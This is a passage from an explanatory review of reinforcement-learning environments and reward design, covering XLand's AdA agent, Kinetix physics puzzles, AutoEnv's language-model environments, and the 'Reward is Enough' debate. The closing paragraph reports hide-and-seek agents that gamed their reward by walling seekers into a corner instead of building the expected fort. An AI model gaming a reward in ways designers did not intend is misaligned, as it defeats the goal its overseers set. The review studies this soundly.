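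AdA learned from the goal reward without the alternating reward used in 2021, although it copied a smaller trained agent for its first four billion steps. On 1,000 new tasks from the training generator, extra trials improved its score in more than 80% of cases. On 30 tasks designed by hand, its median score rose with practice at least as steeply as that of human players. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required pushing one object with another, which was extremely rare in training.

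The team then compared agents trained on two pools of tasks:

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents of the same size did better on new tasks after training on the large pool, especially on the tasks that were hardest for them. This is one of the cleaner tests of variety outside locomotion, because the kind of reward stayed the same. The larger of two networks gained more, which matches the CoinRun results, in which a larger network made better use of extra levels. However, each condition had only one training run. Agents that trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the pool also did far worse than agents whose tasks were selected to match their current ability.

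### Generated physics puzzles

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, came closer to the original proposal by using one reward for every task. Each level is a two-dimensional scene of circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters, and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Success earns 1 and touching red earns −1. A smaller term rewards progress:

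$$r_t = \kappa\,(d_t - d_{t+1})$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the green and blue shapes and $\kappa$ is a small weight. The same rule can describe a walker, a pinball machine or a car that has to jump a gap.

A program generated tens of millions of levels, many of them trivial or impossible, so Matthews and colleagues trained the agent mainly on levels with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its success rate. This quantity is largest when the agent succeeds half the time, which is also why a half-mastered hurdle is the most informative. Two regret-based methods, prioritised level replay and ACCEL, did no better than random sampling in preliminary tests.

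The test set consisted of 74 hand-designed levels. After five billion steps, agents solved most of the small levels on the first attempt and some of the medium ones. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven, perhaps because more of the large generated levels were impossible.

A further test placed the target out of reach at the top of the scene, so the best the agent could do was move its body directly underneath. It did this very well with a car and a body driven by thrusters, and somewhat less well with a snake. With 2,000 randomly assembled bodies, the correlation between the positions of the body and the target was weaker but still positive. The agent had learned something about moving bodies in general, but not enough to control every body well.

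In the Car-Ramp level, a car must first back away from the target to gain speed for a jump. This is a small version of the retreat problem, since backing away reduces the progress reward. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded in about 5% of attempts, which was enough for a little further training to make it reliable.

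Varied training can therefore help an agent get past a deceptive reward by teaching it skills it would not have found on the task itself. Matthews and colleagues stress that this was rare, occurring on two of the 74 levels. The general agent had also already trained for five billion steps, and no comparison agent spent those steps on a narrower set of levels. The result therefore shows that pretraining helped, but not how much of the benefit came from variety.

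### Language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command, a move in a game or a piece of code. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning with a reward for checkable success: a program runs the code's tests or compares an answer with the correct one, then returns 1 or 0. For task $x$ and response $y$, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \text{check}_x(y)$$

Unlike a new hurdle course, which can use the existing reward, a new coding problem needs its own tests. Adding such environments therefore adds rewards, each of which can be wrong. If every check had an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw, a set of 36 would contain at least one flawed check about 52% of the time.

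Another difference is that a walker begins with random torques, while a language model has already learned a great deal from text. If the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts before training, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 80% has made an existing skill reliable, which is useful, but it has not produced a new one. A fair test should therefore measure how often the untrained model solves a problem at least once in many attempts.

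Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, built a collection of environments that could support such tests. Their system uses language models to write text-based environments, each with its own rules and reward, at an average cost of $4.12 per environment. Of 100 themes, 65 led to environments that passed automatic checks. One check discarded an environment if a weaker model consistently outscored a stronger one, because the environment's reward was then probably close to random. The researchers kept 36 environments with 358 levels. Seven language models scored between 12% and 49% of the estimated maximum on them.

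One experiment shows how much these agents rely on what they already know. When Zhang and colleagues kept the rules of some environments the same but reversed the meanings of the displayed words, as if poison restored health and water reduced it, performance fell by 68.8%.

In most of the learning experiments, a second language model read records of the agent's attempts and rewrote the agent's prompt or program. One experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to imitate examples. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores as percentages of the estimated maximum.

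| Environments | Model | Before learning | Best single method | Best method for each environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.5 | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| 6 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.0 | 43.0 | 46.3 |
| 36 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.4 | 42.4 | 47.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of any fixed learning method shrinks quickly as environments become more diverse, from about 8 points with six environments to 3 with 36. The comparison is weak because the model and the set of methods changed along with the number of environments. They also plot a running average of the gains, adding environments from largest gain to smallest. With this ordering, the average can never rise, whatever the environments have in common. For example, gains of 10, 6, 2 and −2 give running averages of 10, 8, 6 and 4.

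The last column also needs caution because it takes the highest of several scores in each environment, and some of those will be high by luck. Still, different methods did suit different environments. One method raised DeepSeek's average score from 35.0 to 38.7 but lowered its score in one environment from 20 to 10. In another environment, every method scored zero.

The prompt and program edits adapted the agent to one environment at a time, and the tests used new levels of the same environment, so these results don't show whether training on more environments helps or harms an agent. According to Zhang and colleagues, most work on agents that learn from experience also stays within one family of environments, such as coding, search or games.

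A direct test would train copies of one model by reinforcement learning on 1, 5 and 30 environments, with pass-or-fail rewards and the same total number of attempts, then evaluate every copy on six environments that none had seen. Repeating the experiment with different training environments would show whether any improvement came from the number of environments or from one particularly useful environment.

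### The "reward is enough" debate

In the 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton extended the claim to intelligence as a whole. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that seeks food, for instance, needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social understanding to keep them from rivals. The reward can be simple because the environment creates the need for these abilities. They suggested that even a reward for collecting round pebbles could require a wide range of abilities in a rich enough environment.

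Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*. They objected to the assumption that a single number can represent everything an agent should care about, and argued for rewards with a separate number for each objective. In an invented example, three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. A designer who wants neither score to be very low prefers the third. But if the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the third policy always earns 4 and one of the others always earns at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third.

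A designer could avoid this problem by rewarding the agent with the lower of its two totals at the end of the episode. That reward is still a single number, so the example is an argument against weighted sums, not all scalar rewards. This fix does not address Vamplew and colleagues' other concerns. They argue that an agent with separate objectives can adjust more easily when people's priorities change, and they consider a powerful agent that maximises one number an unacceptable safety risk.

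David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, found a different limit in 2021 when they proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. One example is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in every state, and so is switching between them. Adding the previous direction to the state solves this case, but the designer has to know to add it.

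Hide-and-seek, XLand and Kinetix all support the idea that a simple reward can produce varied abilities within their own worlds, where designers chose objects and rules that made tool use or jumping worthwhile. They give less support to the idea that reward is sufficient in practice. XLand's agents needed a different reward to begin learning, and in Car-Ramp an agent with no prior training did not learn to cross the gap, even though its reward correctly ranked success above failure.

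In a game, the score largely defines the task, so experiments in games do not test whether one number can express what people want. But one variant of hide-and-seek shows that agents can earn a reward in a way the designers did not expect. Baker and colleagues rewarded hiders for keeping food from the seekers and expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and walled them in with boxes.
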